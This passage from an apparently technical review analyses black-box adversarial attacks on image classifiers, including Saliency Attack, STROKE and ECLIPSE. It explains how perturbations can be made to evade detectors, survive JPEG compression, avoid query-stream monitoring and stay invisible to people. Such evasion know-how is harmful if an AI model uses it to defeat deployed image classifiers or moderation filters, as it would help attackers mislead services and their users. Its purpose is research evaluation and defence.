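Xu, Evans and Qi set the detection threshold so that no more than 5% of the clean images used for tuning exceeded it. At that rate, a service could face up to 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary uploads. The best combination for ImageNet used three simplified copies of each image and caught 86% of successful adversarial images. It caught 98–100% of those from Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack but only 43% of those from FGSM, a basic one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner's attacks often make smaller changes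 than others of their type, so the detector did better on perturbations that are harder to see.

This makes sense because the detector looks for a change in the prediction after it simplifies the image. Simplifying tends to remove a very small, precise perturbation, which changes the prediction sharply, but a cruder one can survive and produce the same wrong answer both times. FGSM also often produces wrong labels with low confidence, which leaves less room for the probabilities to change. A perturbation built to survive preprocessing should therefore pass this detector more easily too.

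The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with minimal visual distortion. So a change can be hard for both a person and a detector to notice, but an attacker who aims only for a small perturbation may not achieve both.

### Detection by learning the traces

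A second kind of detector is a separate classifier that learns to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Some look for unusual energy in the fine wave patterns that JPEG rounds most heavily, and others for unusual activity inside the target network. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, use the statistics of natural photographs. Their software subtracts the local average from each pixel and divides by the local contrast:

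$$\hat I=\frac{I-\mu}{\sigma+c},$$

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In ordinary photographs, the results follow a fairly regular bell-shaped curve. A perturbation changes the curve's shape and width, and the detector learns to recognise those changes.

Such a detector can pick up changes that nobody could see because it combines evidence from the whole image. Suppose the fine detail in a photograph has a standard deviation of 3 grey levels, and an attacker adds noise with a standard deviation of half a level. The variance rises from 9 to 9.25, or 2.8%. With 50,176 independent pixels, chance alone would typically move the measured variance by only 0.6%, so the rise stands out. But measuring the rise requires the variance from before the attack, which differs between cameras, scenes and compression settings, and detectors that learn from examples can only estimate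 it.

Kherchouche and colleagues note that existing detectors often work against some attacks but not others, and that several reach high detection rates only by rejecting many clean images. An attack that leaves traces unfamiliar to a detector may evade it even if a person would notice the change.

Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, to rate the same kinds of images as their human participants. It gave negative ratings to 95% of NCF's heavily recoloured images but to only 29% of AdvPP's. Its average rating for AdvPP's images was +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people's was −0.52. Here people noticed changes that GPT-4o mostly missed, the reverse of what happened with Carlini and Wagner's small perturbations, though newer models may do better.

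Researchers have to measure visibility and detectability separately. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Saliency Attack*, where the attack changes only part of the main object. They measure visibility with MAD, and detectability with feature squeezing and a trained detector.

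## Which part of the image should be changed?

An attacker who changes only part of a picture has fewer values to search and leaves fewer altered pixels for anyone to notice. If the attacker changes a share s of the image's d values, each by exactly ε, the perturbation has an L2 size of

$$\|\delta\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt{s\,d}.$$

A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values. Parsimonious Attack moves every value up or down by the full ε, which at ε = 0.05 gives an L2 size of 22.17, the figure Dai and colleagues report. Changing 3% of the values by the same amount gives about 3.8. The L2 size grows with the square root of the number of values changed, so halving it means cutting the altered area to a quarter.

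Restricting the changes to a region also limits how much the attacker can lower the classifier's score. For small changes, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values in the region. If the region holds half of the image's total, the largest possible drop is half of what it would be if the attacker could change the whole image.

Limiting the search to one region can still make it faster, but as with low frequencies, only if the region holds more than its share of the gradient's squared length. For example, a region with 35% of the values and 70% of the squared length doubles the squared cosine for the same number of queries. The attacker has to guess where such a region is without seeing the gradient.

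### Choosing a region without access to the target

The cheapest guess uses only the images the attacker already has. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, improve the targeted version of Boundary Attack. At each step they compute a mask from the difference between the current image and the original:

$$M=|x_{\text{adv}}-x|.$$

They multiply the random noise by M, value by value, then rescale the result to the noise's original length. This makes the noise ten times as strong where the two images differ by 0.5 as where they differ by 0.05. They reason that the attack would later have to undo any change to an area where the images already match.

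Brunner and colleagues tested the mask on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one randomly chosen target label and up to 15,000 queries. An attack counted as successful once the L2 size of the change fell below 25.89, which is equivalent to changing every value of a 299 × 299 image by 0.05. The mask raised the success rate from 33% to 44%. It helped more with Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics, where it raised the success rate from 57% to 80% and cut the median number of queries from 10,826 to 5,485. The method suits only attacks that start from a different picture, because in an attack like SimBA, which starts from the clean image, the mask would be zero everywhere.

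Another option is salient object detection. A separate neural network, trained to outline the main object in a photograph, gives every pixel a score from 0 to 1, and the attacker changes only the pixels that score above a threshold. This requires no queries to the target model and no knowledge of it, but the target model may not rely on the parts of the picture that stand out.

An attention map from a surrogate model comes closer to that. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses class activation mapping, which highlights the parts of a picture that led a network to its label. The paper's attack, LMOA, keeps every pixel where the surrogate's map isn't zero as a candidate for change. It then maintains a population of perturbations, combines and mutates them, and favours those that no other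 perturbation beats on both the target's confidence and L2 size. This produces a set of compromises between strength and visibility. The paper reports almost 100% success on ImageNet. ECLIPSE, an attack by Panebianco and colleagues, also takes a mask from a surrogate, using the related method Grad-CAM.

Dai and colleagues object that such maps are useful only if the surrogate resembles the target, which in practice requires knowing something about the target's training data. With a hard mask, a poor surrogate weakens the attack because the attacker can never change the pixels that the mask wrongly excludes.

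*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using the surrogate only to decide the order in which to try the pixels. For each pixel, the attacker tries all eight ways of moving its three colour values up or down by ε. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 queries, and one over a 224 × 224 image would take 401,408, so on large images the attacker needs to try the important pixels early. In the paper's experiments, ordering the pixels with an adversarially trained surrogate took fewer queries than a random order and made the changes less visible. If the surrogate ranks the pixels badly, the attack takes longer but can still reach every pixel.

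### How Saliency Attack works

Saliency Attack, by Dai and colleagues, uses salient object detection and needs the target's scores. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Run the detector on the original image and keep every pixel that scores at least 0.1.
2. Resize the image to 256 × 256 and cut it into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, ignoring whatever lies outside the mask.
3. For each block, submit the image once with the block raised by ε and once with it lowered. Record which sign reduces the margin more, and by how much.
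4. Take the block with the largest effect and keep its change if the margin is now the smallest so far.
5. Split that block into four and try flipping the sign of each quarter. Keep a flip that helps, split that quarter again, and continue down to single pixels or until no flip helps.
6. Go back to the next-best block. When the blocks run out, start again with blocks half as wide. Stop as soon as the label changes.

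Suppose the margin is 2.0 and raising a block on a dog's ear lowers it to 1.6. Flipping one quarter of that block might lower it further, to 1.4. The flip doesn't increase the altered area, because it only replaces +ε with −ε. Since refinement makes each block lower the margin more, the attacker needs fewer blocks and the total area stays small. In the main test, the finished perturbations covered 3.4% of the image on average, the area of about nine full blocks.

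Starting with larger blocks changes the label in fewer queries but leaves larger patches. With very small blocks, the attacker uses much of the query budget on the first round of testing. Dai and colleagues found the highest success rate at a starting size of 16 pixels.

Square blocks also cut across the edges of objects. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) instead changes superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar colour. The paper reports that using superpixels with a new search method raised success rates by an average of 2.10% over existing attacks, mostly on models built to resist attacks.

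### Fewer successes, but far less visible ones

Dai and colleagues tested the attack against the Inception-v3 network on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. They also added the same kind of mask to two existing attacks. They measured the ordinary success rate and also counted the successes with a MAD score of at most 30, which they treat as basically invisible. The query averages cover only successful attacks and come from Dai's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, which extends the original paper.

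| Attack | Success | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed | Average MAD | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 57.7 | 222 |
| Square Attack with mask | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 38.7 | 576 |
| Parsimonious Attack | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100% | 53.0 | 745 |
| Parsimonious Attack with mask | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 45.4 | 843 |
| Li and Chen | 96.9% | 23.7% | 19.8% | 37.9 | 699 |
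| Saliency Attack | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 12.6 | 1,947 |

Saliency Attack failed on more images than any other attack in the table and took almost nine times as many queries as Square Attack. But once the visibility limit applied, it succeeded on 85.8% of images, compared with 2.4% for Square Attack. *Sensitive region-aware black-box adversarial attacks* (2023) uses an evolutionary method to search for a sensitive region. It reports 96.43% success while changing just under 20% of the pixels in ImageNet images, a much larger area than Saliency Attack needs.

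The size of Saliency Attack's lead depends partly on which version of Li and Chen's attack it was compared with. Dai and colleagues used the version with a fixed visibility weight, as the average of 699 queries in the table shows. Another version chooses the weight separately for each image. In Li and Chen's own tests on Inception-v3, that version averaged 7,311 queries, which fits the budget of 10,000, and its distortion (1 − SSIM) was about a fifth of the fixed-weight version's. It might have come much closer to Saliency Attack.

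The limit of 30 is also rough. The researchers chose it by looking at sample images Boundary Attack had produced at different MAD scores, without a user study. This matters little on Inception-v3, because Saliency Attack's average of 12.6 is far below the limit. On ResNet-50, where the thesis repeats the test, the average was 24.5. The attack succeeded on 97.2% of those images, but on only 67.3% within the limit, compared with 1.6% for Square Attack. A slightly stricter limit could lower the 67.3% considerably.

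MAD also gives the whole picture a single score. Saliency Attack changes pixels by about 13 grey levels on a dog's nose or ear, where people tend to look, and a viewer might notice such a patch even though the picture scores well. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports showing the images to volunteers.

### Would a detector catch it?

Dai and colleagues tried two detectors on 1,000 images. Feature squeezing, which compares the model's predictions for an image and simplified copies of it, flagged 21.2% of Saliency Attack's images and 47.8% of Square Attack's. Adding only the mask to Square Attack lowered its rate to 26.1%. The other detector was a network designed to find hidden messages in pictures, which they retrained on clean and adversarial images. It flagged 50.4% of Saliency Attack's images, 85.4% of Square Attack's and 63.1% of Square Attack's with the mask.

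They interpret the 50.4% as random guessing, which would be right only if the detector also flagged about half of all clean images. They don't report its false-alarm rate. If it flagged 5% of clean images, catching half of the adversarial ones would be useful. They also trained the detector on seven attacks at once, most of which leave much larger traces than Saliency Attack. A defender who expected Saliency Attack could train on its images alone and would probably catch more.

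The result for feature squeezing may be due to its simplified copies getting the same wrong label as the submitted image. One copy has 5 bits per value, so its levels are about 8 grey levels apart. Rounding to these levels can't erase a change of 13 grey levels, which always moves a value to a different level. Another copy is made with a median filter, which hardly affects the inside of a block where every pixel moved by the same amount.

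But the rate may also be low because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, when the wrong label is barely ahead of the right one. Even if a simplified copy went back to the right label, the probabilities might change too little to set off the alarm.

### How much does the mask contribute?

To separate the mask from the refinement, Dai and colleagues ran four versions of their attack on 1,000 images, again against Inception-v3.

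| Version | Success | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | Average queries | Average MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement inside the salient region | 93.6% | 86.2% | 1,958 | 12.9 |
| Refinement over the whole image | 95.5% | 79.6% | 2,563 | 16.4 |
| Refinement outside the salient region | 78.2% | 57.0% | 3,128 | 21.6 |
| Simple greedy search inside the salient region | 56.0% | 50.7% | 2,727 | 12.9 |

Removing the mask slightly raised the ordinary success rate, but it lowered the success rate within the visibility limit by 6.6 percentage points and increased the number of queries by 31%. In the examples the researchers examined, the perturbations were the same or almost the same with and without the mask. The refinement mostly finds the influential parts of the object without the mask, but it has to test the background first.

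The thesis combines query count and visibility by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate within the limit. This gives 2,271 queries per unnoticeable success with the mask and 3,220 without it. But the averages leave out failed attacks, which are more common with the mask. If every failure used all 10,000 queries, the figures would be about 2,870 and 3,640, and the mask would save 21% of the queries instead of 29%.

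The exact outline of the mask hardly matters either. Dai tried two detection networks with five thresholds each. The success rate within the limit stayed between 84.3% and 86.0%, even though the two networks sometimes outlined clearly different areas. All the masks in the examples covered the critical parts, such as the dog's face.

The greedy search, which uses blocks of one fixed size, is a weak baseline. It succeeded on 56.0% of images with 32-pixel blocks and only 35.4% with 16-pixel blocks, though the smaller blocks made much fainter changes, with an average MAD of 4.8. Square Attack is a better baseline for the refinement because it works well without a mask. The table below combines the two experiments and shows success within the visibility limit.

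| Search method | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack (10,000 images) | 2.4% | 22.8% |
| Refinement (1,000 images) | 79.6% | 86.2% |

Most of Saliency Attack's advantage comes from its refinement search, which starts from the clean image and adds a few effective blocks. Replacing Square Attack's search with the refinement adds 77 percentage points without a mask and 63 with one. The mask adds 20 points to Square Attack and 7 to the refinement. It helps most when the search would otherwise cover the whole picture.

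But the mask doesn't help every attack of that kind. Parsimonious Attack's rate within the limit fell from 14.8% to 12.6% with the mask, although its average MAD improved. Dai's explanation is that the attack's greedy local search already does a similar job to the mask.

### Attacking the background

In the ablation, the attack still fooled the network on 78.2% of images when it changed only the background. The background is larger than the salient region, so a shortage of pixels can't explain the lower success rate. Background perturbations changed 6.5% of the image, compared with 3.8% for those inside the salient region, and their average MAD was 68% higher. Their L2 size was only 33% larger, so a change of a given size seems to have been easier to see in the background, perhaps because backgrounds are often smooth or out of focus.

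Li and Chen tested the same idea using ImageNet's object bounding boxes. They changed only pixels outside the box, on images where at least 10% of the picture lay outside it, and allowed up to 40,000 queries. With ε = 0.05, they succeeded on 90.1% of images against Inception-v3, 93.8% against ResNet-50 and 94.7% against VGG-16. They attribute this to convolutional networks gradually combining information from the whole picture, so that the surroundings also affect the label.

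Keeping the changes outside the object raised the average number of queries to between 3,104 and 4,275, from between 251 and 845 when the attacker could change any pixel. Li and Chen conclude that this restriction reduced the visible distortion. Their figures only partly support this, since 1 − SSIM fell slightly for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 but rose from 0.072 to 0.074 for VGG-16.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern at the much smaller scale of single pixels in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*. They separated each picture into foreground and background and searched for a pixel whose change would alter the label. They found such pixels in both parts, but the foreground was far more vulnerable. Starting with the main object should therefore save an attacker queries, but a defender who protects only the object leaves most images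 open to attack.

### Visible strokes on a small area

An attack that changes only a small region can still change it a lot. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin coloured rectangles over about 1% or 2% of the picture. It sets no limit on how much a covered pixel may change, and the result looks like scratches or pen marks.

The attacker uses no mask. For each new stroke, they try 25 random combinations of position, angle and colour and keep the one that most lowers the confidence in the original label. A stroke of 24 × 2 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image, so reaching the 2% limit takes at least 21 strokes and about 525 queries. After that, the attacker removes one stroke at a time, tries 25 replacements, and keeps a replacement only if it works better than the old stroke. The 2% limit applies to the average over all the images that the software attacks together,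 so a single image can exceed it.

On ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of 500 images at the 2% setting, with an average of 796 queries. Replacing old strokes helped most when the attack could cover less of the image. With slightly shorter strokes, it raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. As with Saliency Attack, the search can find a good region on its own, and improving earlier changes lets the attacker alter a smaller area.

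If pixel values and stroke colours are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, strokes change the values they cover by a root-mean-square average of about 0.41. By the size formula, covering 2% of a 224 × 224 image then produces a perturbation with an L2 size of about 22, which is larger than if every value in the image changed by 0.05. Saliency Attack's perturbations on ResNet-50 had an average L2 size of 4.2.

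This much larger change gained little against an ordinary network. Saliency Attack succeeded on 97.2% of images against ResNet-50, and its successful attacks averaged 676 queries. If its failures used the full 10,000 queries, the average over all images would be about 940, not far from STROKE's 796, which includes failures. The two tests used different images, so small differences between their results mean little.

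Strong strokes are more useful where a limit on pixel changes would hinder the attack. STROKE succeeded on every image against two adversarially trained networks, and needed fewer queries than against the ordinary ResNet-50. Those networks were trained to resist small changes spread over the image, which prepared them poorly for a few large ones. PatchGuard, a defence designed for localised changes, did better, holding the success rate to 55.2% and raising the average number of queries to 4,817.

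### Would the changed region survive preprocessing?

Gupta and colleagues also photographed their adversarial images with a phone, from 20 cm away and without tilt, and passed the photographs to a ResNet-50. Their attack's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and that of IMPACT, a rival attack that uses irregular patches, fell from 85% to 52%. They call the experiment preliminary, but it shows that altering an image before it reaches the network can weaken both attacks.

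Dai and colleagues did not test whether Saliency Attack survives image preprocessing. Feature squeezing simplifies copies of the image only to detect attacks, and the model still labels the image the attacker submitted. They leave adversarial training and other defences that strengthen the model to future work.

The perturbation's shape gives some reason to expect it to survive cropping and JPEG compression. Cropping a 256 × 256 picture to its central 224 × 224 removes only the outermost 16-pixel blocks, and the main object usually lies further in. If the software compresses the picture at 256 × 256, each 16-pixel block lines up with four JPEG blocks. Raising the brightness of a whole JPEG block by 13 grey levels changes its average-brightness coefficient by about 100, and at quality 50 JPEG normally rounds that coefficient to a multiple of 16. Nearly all of the change would therefore survive,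 although finer sign flips inside a block would survive less well.

The stopping rule could undo this advantage, as it probably did for SimBA-DCT, because Saliency Attack also stops when the wrong label is only just ahead. The search formula has a setting for how far ahead the wrong label must be before the attack stops, but Dai left it at zero. Raising it would probably help the images survive preprocessing, but also alter more blocks and make the change more visible.

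## Can one attack meet all the requirements at once?

Saliency Attack is hard to see, but nobody has shown that its images survive compression. Panebianco and colleagues designed the ECLIPSE attack to make images that keep their effect after JPEG compression, that a detector cannot tell from ordinary photographs, and that look unaltered to people. They measured all three properties for ECLIPSE, SimBA, SimBA-DCT and the L∞ version of Square Attack.

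### How ECLIPSE works

ECLIPSE is a targeted, score-based attack. In the experiments, the attacker starts with a photograph of a cat and tries to raise the target model's score for "dog" above 0.5:

1. Run Grad-CAM on a surrogate model to make a heat map of the parts of the photograph that matter most to it. This takes no queries.
2. Pick a random batch of colour values. Raise each one separately, submit the image, and record how much the "dog" score changes.
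3. Blur the resulting map of score changes. Values not yet sampled count as zero, and measurements from earlier rounds stay in the map.
4. Add the blurred map to the image, trim any change larger than ε, and submit the result.
5. Keep the new image if the score rose. Otherwise, go back to the previous one. Return to step 2 until the score passes 0.5.

Keeping only changes that improve the score is called hill climbing. If ĝ is the map of score changes, G is the Gaussian blur and η is the step size, step 4 tries

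$$x'=x+\eta\,\frac{G*\hat g}{\max(G*\hat g)}.$$

The step size starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 5% after each success, but never below 0.02.

The blur assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so one measurement also gives an estimate for the pixels around it. ECLIPSE's reported median is 8,125 queries. This number and the medians for two variants are all multiples of 65, which would fit 64 samples and one check per round. If so, the median attack would take 125 rounds and sample 8,000 values, about 5% of a 224 × 224 colour image. A 3 × 3 pixel blur could spread those measurements to up to 48% of the image.

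The heat map only determines where the attacker samples. The mask first covers the whole picture, then shrinks over 50 rounds to the hottest areas. Once the attacker has sampled three quarters of the remaining area, it samples from the whole picture again. A poor surrogate therefore slows the attack but can't permanently exclude the pixels that matter.

### The comparison with older attacks

Panebianco and colleagues ran each attack on 150 cat photographs with ε = 0.1, then compressed the results. The target model was a ResNet152V2 and the surrogate was a DenseNet201. They counted an image as surviving if compression lowered its "dog" score by less than 0.05 or raised it.

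The detector was a classifier that checked the wave patterns in each image for unusual strengths. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To measure visibility, 127 people rated how visible the changes to images were, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible). The last column gives the share of ratings that were 0 or 1.

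| Attack | Survived JPEG | Lost less than 0.3 of the score | Detector AUC | Rated invisible or slightly visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% | 0.96 | 8.94% |

Each older attack fails badly on at least one property. SimBA-DCT's changes are the hardest to see, but compression undoes nearly all of them. Square Attack survives almost as often as ECLIPSE, but both people and the detector easily notice it. In *TIGA* (2026), which tested a different task, only 2.43% of SimBA's images still fooled detectors of AI-generated pictures after compression at quality 30.

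28 of ECLIPSE's images survived, against 23 of Square Attack's, a difference that could easily be chance. ECLIPSE's advantage is in the other two properties.

ECLIPSE needs many queries to do this, with a median of 8,125 and an interquartile range of more than 11,000. Panebianco and colleagues describe its query use as comparable to SimBA's. SimBA-DCT and Square Attack needed fewer queries, although Square Attack never reached the target label on 13 of the 150 images.

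### The blur helps survival but shows

To see what each part contributes, Panebianco and colleagues removed the blur and the surrogate's mask in turn.

| Version | Survived JPEG | Median loss of score | Detector AUC | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 8,125 |
| Without blur | 0.67% | 0.36 | 0.68 | 12,870 |
| Without surrogate | 16.00% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 9,880 |

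Without the blur, only one image in 150 survived JPEG compression, and the attack needed 58% more queries. But when participants compared the two versions side by side, over half found the perturbation more visible in the blurred one.

This is probably because the blurred version changes more of the picture. By the same arithmetic as before, the median attack without blur can change only the values it samples, which number about 12,700, or 8% of a 224 × 224 image. However, the answer options in the side-by-side test suggest that the blurred version always appeared on the left, so a habit of choosing the left image could explain part of the result.

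Panebianco and colleagues' figures show that removing the blur reduced survival. Their discussion says that removing it improved survival, but they probably meant that adding it did.

The surrogate matters much less. Without it, the median number of queries rose by 22%, survival fell by only four images, and more than 60% of participants saw no difference. The detector did better without the mask, but its AUC was 0.71 (±0.14), so the size of the detector's improvement is uncertain.

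### Why 89% is not the survival rate

Panebianco and colleagues conclude that ECLIPSE achieves "adversarial success in 89% of cases" after compression, compared with 27% for Square Attack. Both figures are the percentage of images that lost less than 0.3 of their "dog" score, a much easier test than keeping the wrong label.

The attack stops as soon as the score passes 0.5. An image that falls from 0.51 to 0.22 has lost less than 0.3, so it counts towards the 89%. The median loss of 0.15 would take the score from 0.51 to 0.36. Since the photograph shows a cat, most of the remaining probability is likely to go to "cat", and the model would then give the right answer again.

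The survival rate of 18.67% is closer to what an attacker cares about, but it isn't exactly a success rate either. A "dog" score that falls from 0.51 to 0.47 counts as surviving, even if "cat" now has 0.50. Conversely, "dog" could still be the top label with 0.36 if several other animals shared the rest. Panebianco and colleagues don't report how many images the model still labelled "dog", or which JPEG quality they used.

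For the other three attacks, the median loss was 0.5. In the typical case, compression wiped out almost the whole "dog" score.

### Leaving a margin

An attacker could continue until the wrong label is well ahead. With only two labels in play, a score of p corresponds to a gap between the network's raw outputs of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A fall from 0.51 to 0.36 lowers this gap by about 0.62. If the attacker had continued until "dog" reached 0.90, the same reduction in the gap would leave "dog" at 0.83. By this estimate, stopping at about 0.65 instead of 0.5 would let half of ECLIPSE's images keep the wrong label.

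SimBA would need a far larger margin. If compression lowers its score from 0.51 to 0.02, the gap falls by 3.9, so the attacker would need a score of about 0.98 before compression to compensate. A margin therefore seems most useful for a perturbation that already survives compression fairly well. These estimates assume that compression lowers the gap by the same amount at any starting score, which nobody has tested for ECLIPSE.

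Older evidence suggests a high score alone may not be enough. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) compared perturbations of three strengths on a network that labelled 58% of clean images correctly.

| Strength | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Average confidence in the original label, before and after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 13%, 41% |
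| 5 | 11% | 26% | 4%, 17% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 4%, 4% |

Before compression, the network gave the original label equally low confidence at strengths 5 and 10. Compression restored some of that confidence at strength 5 but none at strength 10, so the size of the perturbation apparently mattered as well as the score it produced. A more direct stopping rule would be to submit a compressed copy as well and continue until it also gets the wrong label by some margin.

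Either rule requires extra queries and probably makes the change more visible. Both rules would matter less if the target compressed every query, because the score would then already include the effect of compression. In the ECLIPSE experiments, compression came only after the attack had finished, as it would if an attacker perfected an image against one service and then posted it on a website that compresses uploads.

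### Three properties, but not on the same images

ECLIPSE's compression and detection tests used a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, but its visibility survey used ε = 0.05. At 0.1, people would probably notice more of the altered images, as participants did in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* when another attack's budget doubled. At 0.05, fewer images would probably survive compression. The experiments therefore don't show that any single image passed all three tests.

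Even if the budgets were equal, separate percentages would not show how many images meet both requirements. If 18.67% of ECLIPSE's images survive compression and 62.55% have perturbations that are hard to see, anywhere from zero to 18.67% could have both properties. By the same reasoning, the joint share is at most 8.94% for Square Attack, 2.00% for SimBA and 1.33% for SimBA-DCT. These caps treat shares of ratings as shares of images and ignore the change of budget, but they give some support to the claim that ECLIPSE has the best balance of the four. They also show that the joint success rate could be low for all four attacks.

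The detector's AUC of 0.50 is only limited evidence that ECLIPSE images are hard to detect. The detector was 87% accurate on the mix of clean and ECLIPSE images but caught only 1% of the adversarial ones. Clean images must have outnumbered adversarial ones by about seven to one, and the detector labeled nearly everything clean. It may have had too few adversarial examples to learn from, and a better-trained detector might find traces this one missed.

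The test also didn't cover detectors that monitor the stream of queries. ECLIPSE submits long runs of images that differ in a single colour value, which is the kind of repetition such detectors look for. Panebianco and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might need several accounts and a more complicated way of spreading the requests. They also cite a method for evading such monitoring but didn't test ECLIPSE with it.

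The survey's percentages are less reliable than its ranking of the attacks. People who had never heard of adversarial examples rated everything higher, including unaltered photographs, but they ranked the attacks in the same order as the others. The researchers recruited volunteers, probably mostly under 30, through student mailing lists and social media. The survey included every attack's version of each sampled photograph, so people may have recognised repeats and looked for differences. Panebianco and colleagues mention no attention checks, whereas Fazlija and colleagues included six in their own study and excluded anyone who failed two or more.

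All the attacks also had the same task, which was to make one network label images of cats as dogs. Cats and dogs look similar, so a target label such as "elephant" might require a larger and more visible change.

### Attacks since ECLIPSE

Several attacks from late 2025 and 2026 were tested for more than one property, but none of the four below was tested for all of them. A dash means the property is not among the paper's stated measures.

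| Attack | Queries | Processing or defences | Detector | Human study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 8,125, targeted (median) | JPEG | Wave patterns | 127 people |
| *Latent Danger Zone* | 3.29, untargeted (average) | Several defences | – | – |
| Latent Transfer Attack | None | Five defences | – | 8 people |
| SPARC | 72 untargeted, 1,614 targeted (averages) | – | – | – |
| Latent Geometric Chords | Tested up to 10,000 | Adversarial training | – | – |

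*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) proposes the attack closest in aim to ECLIPSE. An image encoder turns the photograph into a compact code. The attacker changes the code, decodes it into a picture and tests randomly resized and cropped copies on a surrogate. The resulting changes are mostly smooth. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the attack averaged 70.8% success against five defences, compared with 47.9% for the best rival.

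People usually noticed the attack, though. Eight participants judged images one at a time and took only 19.0% of the attack's images for originals, compared with 91.5% of clean ones. Images from a rival attack, DiffAttack, passed as originals 57.0% of the time, but its success rate against the defences averaged only 41.6%, so the attack that was harder to notice was again less effective.

The comparison also probably favours the new attack. Its stated budget is 16 grey levels, but it penalises larger changes instead of trimming them. Its images averaged a PSNR of 22.3 decibels, and a perturbation that stays within 16 levels can't have a PSNR below 24.0, so at least some images must have exceeded the budget.

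Smoothing had a different effect here than in ECLIPSE. When Shaar and colleagues regularly smoothed the change to the code, average success fell from 98.2% to 89.9%, while SSIM rose from 0.60 to 0.74. The decoder already produced smooth changes, so extra smoothing probably just made them weaker. In ECLIPSE, the blur turned isolated specks into patches that could survive JPEG compression. Whether smoothing makes a change easier or harder to see seems to depend on what the change looked like before.

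*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) trains an image generator on adversarial examples from two surrogate models. With ε = 16/255, it reports 100% untargeted success against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an average of 3.29 queries and a median of one, so the first image usually works. However, the paper's text and pseudocode describe different attacks. In the text, the attacker queries the target about several candidates at every generation step, which would take far more than three queries. In the pseudocode, the attacker uses the surrogates for the search and queries the target only to check the result, which fits the reported numbers much better. The attack also stops at the first wrong label, without requiring any margin.

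*SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) concentrates on queries and perturbation size. The attacker hides random combinations of superpixels to find those that matter most to the target, then changes them first. Against Inception-v3, the untargeted version succeeded on 99.6% of images with an average L2 size of 2.6. The targeted version succeeded on 65.7%, with an average L2 size of only 0.48. Surprisingly, the harder task needed the smaller change, and the paper doesn't explain why.

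A change that small might not survive being saved as an ordinary image file. A change with an L2 size of 0.48, spread over a whole 299 × 299 colour picture, averages about a quarter of a grey level per value, and rounding to whole levels would erase it. If the attack confines the change to 5% of the picture, it averages about one level in that area, and some of it would survive rounding.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) also searches in the compact code of an image encoder, but uses only the labels the target model returns. The attacker decodes both the original code and the changed one, then adds the difference between the two pictures to the original photograph, which avoids the blur that encoding and decoding would introduce. After 10,000 targeted queries against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the images had an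 average SSIM of 0.960 and an L2 size of 12.8, compared with 0.726 and 21.6 for HopSkipJump.

But each search ends by repeatedly halving an interval to find the exact point where the label changes, so the attack is left with the smallest margin it can find. Going a little further past the boundary would take few extra queries, but it would increase the L2 size and probably lower the SSIM, the two measures Khine and colleagues use to compare their attack with others.

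## How should claims about attacks and defences be tested?

Researchers often rank attacks by average query count, and many papers average only over the images where the attack succeeded. In this invented example, two attacks each try 100 images, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images that get a wrong label | 60 | 95 |
| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 200 |
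| Average queries, each failure counted as 1,000 | 460 | 240 |

Attack B needs about half as many queries as attack A when the average includes the 40 difficult images on which A used its whole query budget. A looks twice as fast as B because its average leaves those images out.

Including failures in the average query count can also change which attack looks more efficient in published results. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compares several attacks on ResNet-50 with at most 100 queries per image. AdvFlow averages 18.3 queries per successful attack and DIFAttack 37.0, but AdvFlow succeeded on 18.6% of images and DIFAttack on 46.7%. If every failure used all 100 queries, the averages over all images are 84.8 for AdvFlow and 70.6 for DIFAttack.

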